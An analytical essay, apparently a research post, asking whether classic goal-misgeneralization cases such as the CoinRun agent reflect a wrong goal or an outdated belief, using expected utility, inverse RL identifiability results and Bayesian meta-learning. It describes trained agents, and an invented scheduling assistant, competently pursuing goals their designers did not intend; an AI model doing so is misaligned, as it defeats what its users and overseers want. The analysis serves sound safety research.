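# Wrong goal or outdated belief? Rereading the standard examples of goal misgeneralization

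## What are the standard examples, and what would it mean to blame a belief?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it pursued a goal other than the intended one. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

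The usual description, the goal reading, is that the agent has an accurate view of the level but the wrong goal, which is to reach the right-hand end. The alternative, the belief reading, is that the agent wants the coin, as its designers intended, but has an outdated belief about where the coin is.

The difference matters because information can correct a belief but need not change a goal. An agent that wants the coin should change course once it learns where the coin is, but an agent that wants the right-hand end can run past the coin even if it knows exactly where it is.

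### How these agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and sometimes gets a reward, which is a number. In CoinRun, the observation is the pixels on the screen, and the reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The learned rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent.

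Langosco and colleagues used a training method that adds another component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the policy shifts towards actions that turn out better than the critic estimated, but the critic never picks actions. In an earlier forum version of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) point out that the policy can therefore choose actions that the critic rates as poor. So "what the agent wants" might have one answer for the policy and another for the critic.

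Two other facts about the set-up affect what we can say about the agents' beliefs. The agents had not seen the altered levels before the main tests, so they had no chance to learn that coins can move. They also had no memory, so each action depended only on the current screen.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. Under many shifts the agent just dies or gets stuck, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalization. Goal misgeneralization requires training that is varied enough to build robust skill. It also requires a proxy goal, which is a different goal that led to the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior after the shift. In CoinRun, the layout of the training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far end.

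The reward is sound in these cases. In CoinRun, for example, the agent is rewarded for collecting coins, which is exactly what the designers want. The agent scores poorly on this reward, unlike an agent that exploits a badly designed reward and scores highly on it.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory, τ, which is the record of what the agent did. One explanation treats it as an agent, a policy that optimizes some reward function R. The other treats it as a device, an unoptimized rule d that maps observations to actions. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by a prior η, which is how likely a candidate is before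 anyone looks at the behaviour:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and the agent mixture gives its test trajectories a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. Bayes' rule then ranks the reward functions that the policy might be pursuing.

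Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated by rule. Some paths led efficiently to the square where the goal used to be. These were clearly classed as the work of an agent, with a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture (lower means likelier). Other paths wandered at random unless they hit a memorised route. These were slightly likelier under the device mixture, at 69 compared with 72 under the agent mixture.

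So the method can tell purposeful behaviour from flailing, but the agents in its mixture differ only in their reward functions. On the grid, the candidate goals are "reach this square", for each accessible square, and "reach the true goal, wherever it is". The mixture doesn't include an agent that wants the true goal but is wrong about its location, so an efficient path to the old square counts as evidence of wanting the old square.

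No one computed these mixtures for CoinRun either. Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and for the game agents they instead propose a goal that seems to fit the behaviour. They rightly allow that other goals might fit, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, but all the alternatives they consider are goals too.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition, which applies to any learning system and not only to reinforcement learning. First, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that someone could tune it to do that task more quickly than they could train a system from scratch. Second, its behaviour before any such tuning must be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. Langosco and colleagues do not include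 the capability requirement, which excludes systems that skilfully pursue the wrong goal only because they are incapable of the intended one.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a network whose behaviour fits a goal can qualify even if nothing inside it resembles one. This makes the definition easy to apply, but we can establish that a case satisfies it without learning much about what is going on inside the network.

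An agent could want the coin but mistakenly believe it is at the right-hand end. It would run there competently, get little reward, and look far more like an optimizer than a device. A little more training might well fix the problem. This agent would count as goal misgeneralization under either definition, so showing that a case meets the definition does not rule out the belief reading, which neither paper was meant to do.

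### Which beliefs could be out of date?

The claim that the agent has a false belief is too vague to test unless we say which belief is false. The standard examples suggest at least five kinds. In the table below, the coin and yellow line examples come from Langosco and colleagues, and the monster, tree and partner examples come from Shah and colleagues.

| What the belief is about | A belief that fitted training | What changed |
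|---|---|---|
| Where the rewarded object is | The coin is at the right-hand end. | The coin lies in a random place. |
| What earns reward | Yellow things pay. | The target line is now red, and a worthless gem is yellow. |
| What the world contains | There are monsters about, so shields are useful. | The monsters are all gone. |
| How the world changes | Trees grow back as fast as I chop them. | The agent has become a faster chopper, and trees run short. |
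| Whether another agent is reliable | My partner visits the coloured spheres in the right order. | The partner visits them in the wrong order. |

Some cases fit more than one row. In the Keys and Chests game of Langosco and colleagues, an agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed at test. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. One could blame a belief about what the world contains, that keys are scarce, or a belief about what earns reward, that collecting keys does. An agent that believes keys are scarce should put less effort into collecting them once it sees them everywhere, while an agent that believes keys earn reward should keep collecting as many as it can.

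Beliefs about what earns reward are harder to separate from goals. Saying that an agent wants reward and believes that keys earn it is nearly the same as saying that it wants keys. This description also changes the intended goal from opening chests to getting whatever earns reward. Attributing such a belief to the agent adds little to the goal reading except different vocabulary, unless there is some sign that the agent would lose interest in keys if it learned that they earn no reward.

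Beliefs about location are easier to tell apart from goals, but a false one doesn't by itself explain what the CoinRun agent does. The agent acts on what is on the screen, and the moved coin appears there at some point. A person who wanted the coin would see it and pick it up. Anyone who blames a belief therefore also has to assume that the agent fails to notice or recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place, or that it expects the coin at the right-hand end so strongly that it disregards what it sees.

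### The wording of the original texts

Langosco and colleagues describe the same agent in three different ways, and in the first they come close to saying this. They write in their introduction that an agent whose coin never moved during training "might not recognize the coin" once it lies in a different place. Failing to recognize the coin is a mistake about the world, and an agent can make it while still wanting the coin. In a caption beside this passage, they write that the agent's "goal of collecting coins" does not generalize, as though the agent had that goal in training and lost it. When they describe the experiment, they write that the agent learned to "move right" and never had the goal of reaching the coin.

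Their general distinction between capabilities and goals is inconsistent in the same way. They write that the two "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function", where dynamics are the rules by which the environment changes. Taken literally, this makes a wrong goal a failure to *understand* what is rewarded, which is a mistaken payoff belief. The position of the coin in a given level fits neither category, because it is a fact about the present state of the game. An error about it is therefore not obviously a failure of capability or of goal.

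The forum version is more explicit about its framing. jbkjr and Langosco define the agent's "behavioral objective" as a goal under the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Taking this stance means ascribing beliefs and desires together. jbkjr and Langosco specify the desire but not the belief, presumably because they take the agent's view of the level to be accurate. But they also report that the network's detection of coins seemed to depend on context, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

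Most later writers state the goal reading without hesitation. Jacob Hilton, who had earlier co-written a study of how a CoinRun agent's network works, commented under the forum version that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the agent learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". A forum post called *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists five goals that the shield-collecting agent might have adopted, including "Collect Shields and Apples" and collecting exactly five shields before turning to apples. The list omits the possibility that the agent wants only apples and collects shields because it expects more monsters.

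The belief wording nonetheless survives in the official *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts. The report explains that a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data", and gives the example of the coin agent, which "ignored the coin and navigated to its original location instead". An agent that wanted the coin but didn't know it had moved would go to the same place. But the report presents the example as a way for models to acquire unwanted goals, and soon afterwards it describes goal misgeneralization as a case where agents "retain capabilities but pursue unintended goals".

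Such phrases are weak evidence, since authors pick them for readability and "might not recognize" is hedged. But they do show that the belief reading comes naturally even to people who hold the other view, and that the standard descriptions were not written to distinguish the two.

### Has anyone defended the belief reading?

The closest thing to a debate took place in the comments on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a forum essay in which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects to the term. He thinks "misgeneralization" suggests an agent that had the right concept and extended it badly. He argues that primates who invent condoms have not misapplied a concept of genetic fitness, because their minds were never aiming at fitness. He is also wary of the idea that smarter systems will outgrow the problem, because a capable AI may fully understand what people mean by happiness and still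 pursue something else.

On the belief reading, the agent has the intended goal and a false belief about the coin. Soares does not discuss CoinRun, but his argument implies that this reading requires something in the agent to be aimed at coins already. Good scores in training cannot establish that, since running to the right earned the same scores.

One reply defends the term by saying that it concerns only a "behavioral goal", one we ascribe to a system to model its behaviour accurately, and that CoinRun shows such a goal differing from the intended one. This usage is reasonable, but the model could equally include a belief, and one would have to ask which combination of goal and belief better predicts the agent's behaviour in new tests. Another commenter, who presents the definition by Langosco and colleagues as "our definition", calls it flawed in many ways. One flaw this commenter gives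 is that an agent might have an inner world model that extends beyond the states of the training environment, so its inner goal would be a different kind of object from the reward function.

Another commenter goes further and doubts that goals matter much at all. The commenter argues that if humans and AI systems shared their methods of reasoning, their science and their facts, they should in principle arrive at the same plans, and agreement on goals would follow. Like the belief reading, this argument emphasizes beliefs over goals. It is hard to accept as it stands, since two people can agree about every fact in a dispute and still want different things. The commenter also offers it as a general thesis about alignment and does not apply it to the coin, the keys or the partner. Nobody appears to have defended the belief reading in print across the standard cases, so it is best treated as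 a hypothesis and tested one case at a time.

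## When do a wrong goal and an outdated belief produce the same behaviour?

To test the belief reading against the goal reading, we need a situation in which they predict different behaviour. Such situations are hard to find because an agent's behaviour depends on both its goals and its beliefs, so a difference in one can cancel out a difference in the other.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, shows how. Suppose an agent is unsure which state the world is in. It gives each state $s$ a probability $P(s)$. It also gives the result of taking action $a$ in that state a utility $U(a,s)$, which measures how much it values that result. The expected utility of the action is

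$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

and the agent takes the action for which this sum is highest. If we multiply the probability of a state by some number and divide every utility in that state by the same number, their products stay the same. So does every choice, provided that the new probabilities still add up to one.

Unusual preferences and a lopsided belief can lead to the same behaviour. One agent might think a coin is equally likely to be nearby or at the far end of a level, but value a coin at the far end ten times as much. It would make the same choice as an agent that values both coins equally but gives the far end a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91.

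A wrong goal and an outdated belief can explain the same behaviour only if the agent's utilities can depend on where the coin is. If we assume that it values coins equally everywhere, we can start to infer its probabilities from its choices, or we can assume that its probabilities are accurate and start to infer its utilities.

### A coin in a corridor

An invented example shows how strong an outdated belief would have to be. A corridor has ten squares, numbered from left to right, and an agent stands on square 4. In training the coin was always on square 10, but now it is on square 2. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.999, so the agent slightly prefers early rewards to late ones.

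Suppose the agent can't see the coin, thinks it must be on square 2 or square 10, and can't turn back once it has set off. An agent that wants to reach square 10 goes right, wherever it thinks the coin is. An agent that wants the coin, and gives square 10 a probability of $p$, goes right if

$$p \times 0.999^6 > (1-p) \times 0.999^2$$

because square 10 is six steps away and square 2 is two steps away. This holds whenever $p$ is above about 0.501. A slight hunch is enough, and nobody watching could tell the two agents apart.

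Suppose the agent's sensor, which reports the wrong square once in 1,000 times, now shows the coin on square 2. The sensor gives this reading with probability 0.999 if the coin is on square 2 and 0.001 if it is on square 10. By Bayes' rule, the reading divides the agent's odds that the coin is on square 10 by 999. An agent that wants the coin still goes right only if those odds were above about 1,000 to 1 before the reading.

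If the agent can turn back, it needs about three times those odds. Checking square 2 first delays it by four steps if the coin is on square 10, while checking square 10 first delays it by twelve steps if the coin is on square 2. If it hasn't seen the coin, it should therefore go right only if it gives square 10 a probability above about 0.75.

| What the agent has seen | Prior odds on square 10 needed to go right, if it can't turn back | The same, if it can turn back |
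|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.004 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| The coin on square 2, once | About 1,000 to 1 | About 3,000 to 1 |
| The coin on square 2, twice, with independent errors | About 1 million to 1 | About 3 million to 1 |

An agent could reach odds of 1,000 to 1 after a long training run. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from repeated trials, gives odds of $n+1$ to 1 that the next coin will be on the right after $n$ levels in which every coin was, so about a thousand levels would be enough. But an agent that keeps looking at the coin gets many sightings, and each independent sighting multiplies the required odds by 999. After three, the agent would need a history of about a billion levels.

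The sightings may not be independent, though. If a network only registers coins that are next to a wall, looking again doesn't help, and we are back to a hunch of 0.501. So when the coin is in plain view, the belief reading is much more promising if it assumes a persistent failure to recognize the coin rather than a very strong prior.

### A comparison that leaves out mistaken beliefs

On their test grid, Langosco and colleagues' agent mixture gave the purposeful paths to the old goal square about eight million times the probability that the device mixture did, if their logarithms are natural. This is strong evidence that the paths were goal-directed. But the agent mixture includes no agents with mistaken beliefs, so the comparison can't distinguish a wrong goal from an outdated belief.

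We could add the missing agents by letting the candidates differ in their beliefs, $b$, as well as in their reward functions, $R$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \sum_b p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R, b)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R, b)$$

An agent that wants the old square and knows where it is takes a short path there. An agent that wants the true goal takes the same path if it is certain that the goal is on the old square. The path is equally probable under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule, observing it leaves their relative odds unchanged from those given by the prior $\eta$.

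The formula for the probability of a path needs to change too. One popular choice, which Langosco and colleagues mention, makes $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, where $R(\tau)$ is the reward the path actually collects. An agent that heads confidently for the wrong square collects nothing, so under this formula it counts as bad at pursuing the true goal. To allow for false beliefs, the formula would have to use the reward the agent expected.

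They also mention a second option, training agents to maximize $R$ and seeing which paths the agents take, but they say this is intractable in practice. The result would depend heavily on where the agents were trained. If they were trained in the original environment, the intended reward might itself predict the run to the old square, because training on that reward produced the run in the first place.

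### What behaviour can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity in this inference. Representational ambiguity arises because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each, don't change what an optimal agent does in any environment. Experimental ambiguity arises because two reward functions that favour different behaviour in some environments may favour the same behaviour in the one observed. For example, if the coin is always on square 10, the agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it wants the coin or square 10.

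Observing the agent in new environments can remove the experimental kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose how the environment works needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to identify the reward function as fully as possible.

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin after the experimenters moved it, but even with the theorem, this doesn't prove that the agent had a different goal. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, and an agent that is wrong about its environment may not. According to the belief reading, the CoinRun agent behaves badly after the shift because it is wrong about where the coin is, so the theorem would not apply to it.

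Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimality. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations, and the paper mentions false beliefs as one result of limited cognitive capacity. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof only requires a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

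Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and by this measure some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person values nothing and has a planner that ignores rewards. In another, the person gets a reward for doing whatever they do anyway. Both take little more space than a description of the behaviour itself. We can also reverse the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation, so that someone who pursues a goal well becomes someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible, and the result is about as simple as the original. The argument is partly informal, since simplicity depends on the programming language and a contrived language could change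 the ranking.

So we can't accept the goal reading merely because it needs no false belief and therefore looks simpler. But the result is less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns the choice among all conceivable planners and reward functions, while both readings describe agents that act sensibly given what they want and believe. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" that they can't derive from behaviour, and sensible planning is a fairly modest one. In the corridor, that assumption is enough to tell the two agents apart once the coin is in view, unless the prior is enormous or the sensor is useless.

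We can also keep the goal fixed and let the beliefs vary. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) does this in its main results, which assume that an agent maximizes a known utility according to a world model that observers can't see. They also assume that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

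Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The AI has learned exactly what happens to patients after each treatment. It then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data equally well. Their equations imply that these patients have a good outcome with probability 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B in one model, and 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B in the other. With the same goal and the same training data, the AI's decision therefore depends on which model it has.

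Bellot and colleagues then prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in a new situation. Decisions are easier to rule out if the new circumstance was common in training. As its frequency in training approaches zero, their bound weakens until it rules out nothing. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. So an agent could want the coin, understand its training levels perfectly, and still do anything when the coin is elsewhere, including running past it.

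This shows that the belief reading is coherent, but not that it's likely. It also leaves open which belief is wrong. In this framework, the world model also predicts reward, so the agent's mistake might be about the reward for reaching a displaced coin rather than about the coin's location.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, let the goal vary instead. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition. They prove that if the goals recommend very different behaviour elsewhere, and the training method might produce any agent that is fully capable in training, then it might produce one that competently pursues the unintended goal in new conditions. The result does not show how often this happens.

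Two of their modelling choices nearly rule out an outdated belief. They define an agent as a map from each distribution shift to a policy, so the agent in effect knows which shift has occurred and chooses its behaviour accordingly. They also assume the agent "is not mistaken about what it observes". They need this assumption to define honesty, their main subject, and don't apply it to CoinRun.

If we do apply it, the result depends on what the agent observes. If the agent observes the coin's position, it can't believe the coin is on square 10 when the coin is on square 2, so the belief reading is false by assumption. If it observes only pixels, it can be right about the pixels and still fail to recognise that they show a coin.

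Neither paper lets goals and beliefs vary freely at the same time. Friedl and colleagues point out that Bellot and colleagues do relax the assumption of a fixed goal, but only for proxy goals that still correlate with the real goal after the shift.

### What extra data would recover both?

Preferences and beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour partly because they take more numbers to describe than a policy does. Rawat and Rust (2026) give formulas for both counts in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For an environment with ten states and two actions, the policy takes 10 numbers, while the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs about where each action leads take 211. Inferring all 211 therefore requires information beyond behaviour.

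Economists often assume that people's beliefs are correct and add some restrictions on the rewards. Others assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, this assumption was enough to infer what the servers believed about how their choice of serve affected their chances.

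Neither approach would settle the CoinRun case, because assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct rules out the belief reading from the start, and assuming that its reward is the coin does the same to the goal reading.

Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that an observer can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it in two environments that work differently enough. This is promising for experiments, but only if the agent understands both environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how wrong an observer's model of an agent can be before it leads to faulty conclusions about the agent's rewards. Treating a misinformed agent as well-informed is one such modelling error.

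*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how to recover a person's goals from a different sort of data, even when the person has false beliefs, by asking them to compare short pieces of behaviour. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One path heads towards the treasure, and an easier one leads to the left-hand edge of the grid. Someone who wrongly thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer the path to the edge. An observer who assumes that this person understands the grid will conclude that they value the left-hand edge for its own sake.

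Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake by scoring each piece of behaviour as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where the sum is the reward collected along the way and $V(s_T)$ is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come. The false belief about the grid goes into $V$, which leaves $r$ as a record of what the person wants.

The theorem assumes that some reward function can express the person's preferences, and that the comparisons all reflect one consistent set of beliefs about the future. It also requires someone to make the comparisons, whereas the CoinRun agent only acts. The agent's critic estimates something like $V$, but it doesn't choose the actions.

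An observer can sometimes infer both goals and beliefs from actions alone. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that infers both from the moves of a player in a grid. The player wants one of four gems and may need keys from closed boxes to reach it. If the player picks up a red key, and only one gem requires a red key, that gem is probably the goal. If the player still needs a blue key but walks past a box, the player probably doesn't think the box contains one. When 100 people rated the player's goals and beliefs, the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs.

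The CoinRun case calls for this kind of inference, but the conditions here make it easier. The observer knows that the goal is one of four gems and that the player plans almost optimally. The model also assumes that the player knows everything about the grid, which rules out explaining the player's behaviour by a false belief. Its general equations include a separate term for beliefs, but allowing false ones would require adding a rule for how the player forms them.

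### Can any goal be rewritten as a belief?

For payoff beliefs, it is nearly right to object that the comparison is empty because any goal can be redescribed as a belief. Suppose one agent wants only reward and believes each outcome $o$ has probability $q(o)$ of giving one unit of it. Another agent doesn't care about reward but values each outcome for its own sake, at $u(o)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. If $q(o)$ equals $u(o)$ for every outcome, both agents rank every action the same way. An agent that believes reaching the end of the level gives reward then behaves just like one that wants to reach the end for its own sake, and moving the coin or rearranging the level can't separate them.

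A wrong goal and an outdated belief can produce different behaviour only if the agent can observe whether it received a reward. An agent that believes reaching the end brings a reward should begin to doubt this when it gets there and receives nothing, whereas one that wants to be at the end has no reason to change course.

An agent may take a long time to abandon an outdated belief. By Laplace's rule, an agent that has received a reward on each of 1,000 visits to the end of a level needs about 1,000 visits without a reward before its estimated chance of getting one falls below 50%. It would adjust sooner if it allowed for the possibility that the rules had changed. Even so, persisting through a few unrewarded visits is only weak evidence of a wrong goal.

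The CoinRun agent has no memory and sees only the current screen, so it can't notice when reaching the end no longer earns reward. Saying that it believes reaching the end earns reward therefore adds nothing to saying that it wants to reach the end. The partner-following agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*, however, observes its past reward, so it has evidence that could change a belief about what earns reward.

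The objection also applies more generally. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every system can be described as pursuing a goal optimally given its beliefs, although the description may be trivial. Their framework uses a single mathematical object to represent both the goal and the environment the agent believes it is in, and they say the two are hard to separate. The agent need not observe whether it has succeeded, so it may sensibly keep trying after it succeeds.

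McGregor and colleagues see the variety of possible descriptions as a strength, because they treat goals and beliefs as an optional way of looking at a system. That suits their purpose, but to know whether information would change what an agent does, we need a description that could turn out to be wrong.

Attributing a belief to an agent explains its behaviour, rather than just redescribing it, only if the belief responds to evidence. An agent that believes the coin is on square 10 should become less sure when it sees a coin on square 2. If nothing it could see would change the belief, the "belief" is just another name for the agent's tendency to go right.

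The belief must also guide more than one behaviour. The agent that thinks both places equally likely but values far-away coins ten times as much goes right, and so does the agent that values all coins equally but gives the far end a probability of 0.91. A choice between two levers can tell them apart. One lever gives a food pellet if the coin is at the far end, and the other gives the same pellet if the coin is nearby. The agent that thinks the far end more likely prefers the first lever, while the other agent has no reason to prefer either. This works as long as the pellet is worth the same to them wherever the coin is.

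An agent's belief about the coin's location should also stay the same when its goal changes. If touching coins began to reduce the agent's reward, and the agent learned this, its belief that the coin is at the far end should lead it to avoid that end. Whether a trained network contains anything that works like this is an empirical question.

*Goal Misgeneralization* also describes an invented scheduling assistant that knows what its user now prefers but pursues a different goal anyway. Because this knowledge is stipulated, the assistant can't have an outdated belief about the user's preferences, so the example clearly illustrates a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent is a real trained system, so we would have to find out what it knows about the coin.

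## Can a trained network hold an outdated belief at all?

A trained network consists of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an observation into an output. None of the numbers is labelled as a belief. If an outdated belief explains what the network does, we should be able to say where the belief is and what would change it.

### Weights, memory and prompts

A network could store a belief in its weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Updating that belief would require further training in situations where it is false. Further training can also change goals, so it is a poor test of whether the original failure came from an outdated belief. If the CoinRun agent learned to fetch displaced coins after extra training, it might have corrected a belief about coins or acquired a new goal of getting them.

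Some networks also have a memory, a second set of numbers that changes at every step and resets when a new episode (one attempt at the task) begins. For these networks, updating means changing behaviour within an episode while the weights stay the same. For example, an agent would be updating if it ran to the right-hand end, found no coin there and turned back to look for it.

A language model can also take in information from its prompt, the text it receives. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, distinguish changes of belief during training from temporary changes from reading a prompt. Friedl and colleagues give an example of how a capable system should update. A weather-reporting AI learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". It should stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from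 how windy it usually is. But a prompt can also contain instructions, so it can change what a model is trying to do as well as what it believes.

The original CoinRun agent has no memory and no prompt, so any belief it has about where coins usually are must be in its weights.

### How training builds in a prior

Suppose that training level $\ell$ comes up with frequency $f(\ell)$, and that a policy $\pi$ earns reward $R(\pi,\ell)$ on it. Training pushes the policy towards the highest average reward,

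$$\sum_\ell f(\ell)\,R(\pi,\ell)$$

This is the formula for expected utility with frequencies in place of probabilities. A policy that maximizes it therefore acts like an agent that wants the reward and uses the training frequencies as its prior.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork and can't see the coin. In training, the coin is on the right in 900 levels out of 1,000, and a sign points to the correct side 80% of the time. The sign points left in 180 of the levels where the coin is on the right, and in 80 of the levels where it is on the left. When the sign points left, going right therefore finds the coin in 180 levels out of 260, so training favours going right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since a sign pointing left only lowers the odds that the coin is on the right from 9:1 to 9:4.

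If the coin later appears on each side equally often, the agent should follow the sign, but it will still go right. It has an outdated prior, although we could also say that it values right-hand coins nine times as much as left-hand ones.

This argument doesn't carry over to CoinRun, where screens with a displaced coin never appeared in training. The policy's behavior on such screens therefore had no effect on its average training reward. Bayes' rule is also undefined for evidence with a prior probability of zero. The agent's behavior on these screens depends on how the network generalizes from the screens it has seen.

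Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, study how an agent should act on levels it hasn't seen. They treat the training levels as evidence about the game and whatever the agent still doesn't know as hidden information. They call the resulting decision problem an epistemic POMDP. Each episode takes place in one of the environments that fit the evidence, and the agent can't see which. They prove that if the true environment is drawn from the prior, a policy's average reward in this problem equals its expected reward at test. The best policy generally needs memory, because what happens early in an episode helps the agent infer which environment it is in.

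Ghosh and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning does not find this policy. In one experiment, an agent saw a picture of a piece of clothing and guessed its label until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. On new pictures, an agent trained by a standard method either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. A variant that worked through the labels in order of confidence did better on new pictures, but not in training.

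An agent without memory can't work through the labels in order, so its best policy is to guess partly at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its confidence in that label. If it is 90% confident in one label and 10% in another, it should guess the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. Ignoring discounting, it makes an average of 0.6 wrong guesses per picture, whereas an agent that always picks the more likely label gets stuck forever on one picture in ten.

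Ghosh and colleagues also tested a method that trains four linked policies on different samples of the training levels, as a rough way to represent uncertainty. They used four games from Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun. On new levels, the method clearly beat standard training in three games and matched it in the fourth. The new levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, so the experiments did not test distribution shift.

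For the belief reading, this means that an agent can act as if it were certain without the long training that would justify certainty. But this certainty is a side effect of training, so calling it a belief is less informative.

### Networks that update like Bayesian learners

The case for belief is stronger in networks with memory. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained such networks on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). In the gambling tasks, the agent chose between two slot machines whose average payouts varied from episode to episode. The researchers picked tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best possible Bayesian strategy, and the trained networks' behavior matched it almost exactly.

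The networks' internal states also resembled those of a Bayesian learner. Mikulik and colleagues could translate a network's memory into the running totals that such a learner would keep, and these totals gave nearly the same outputs as the network. Translating the totals back into the network's memory worked less well. The researchers suspect this is because the networks stored more than they needed, such as the order of a series of coin flips when only the number of heads mattered.

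In a network like this, the weights hold the prior and the memory holds the evidence. For example, one network might train on coins with every possible bias, all equally common, and another on coins so close to fair that its prior is worth 100 earlier flips, half of them heads. Both are then shown 20 flips of a coin, 18 of them heads. If they behave like ideal Bayesian learners, the first network gives the next flip an 86% chance of heads and the second gives it 57%. When the episode ends, the second network's memory resets, and it starts on the next biased coin with the same prior.

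This would be a clear example of an outdated belief. The second network responds to evidence correctly, but its starting point fits coins it is no longer given. The example assumes that the network still behaves like a Bayesian on runs of flips that were very rare in its training. Mikulik and colleagues also warn that training may not reach the optimal policy in more complex tasks.

Later work suggests that agents needn't be so confident in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as though they knew how uncertain things were, and describes changes to training that made agents act differently when they lacked knowledge.

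### Is a memoryless agent just a set of reflexes?

A "belief" may be just another name for a tendency to run right. This worry is stronger for an agent without memory, because it can't revise anything from one moment to the next.

But a memoryless agent can still respond to evidence on the current screen. Suppose some forks in the earlier example have a metal sign that is correct 95% of the time. The best policy goes right when a wooden sign points left, but goes left when a metal sign does, because only the metal sign is reliable enough to outweigh odds of 9 to 1. An agent that behaves like this is weighing evidence against a prior, whereas an agent with a simple tendency to run right would go right in both cases.

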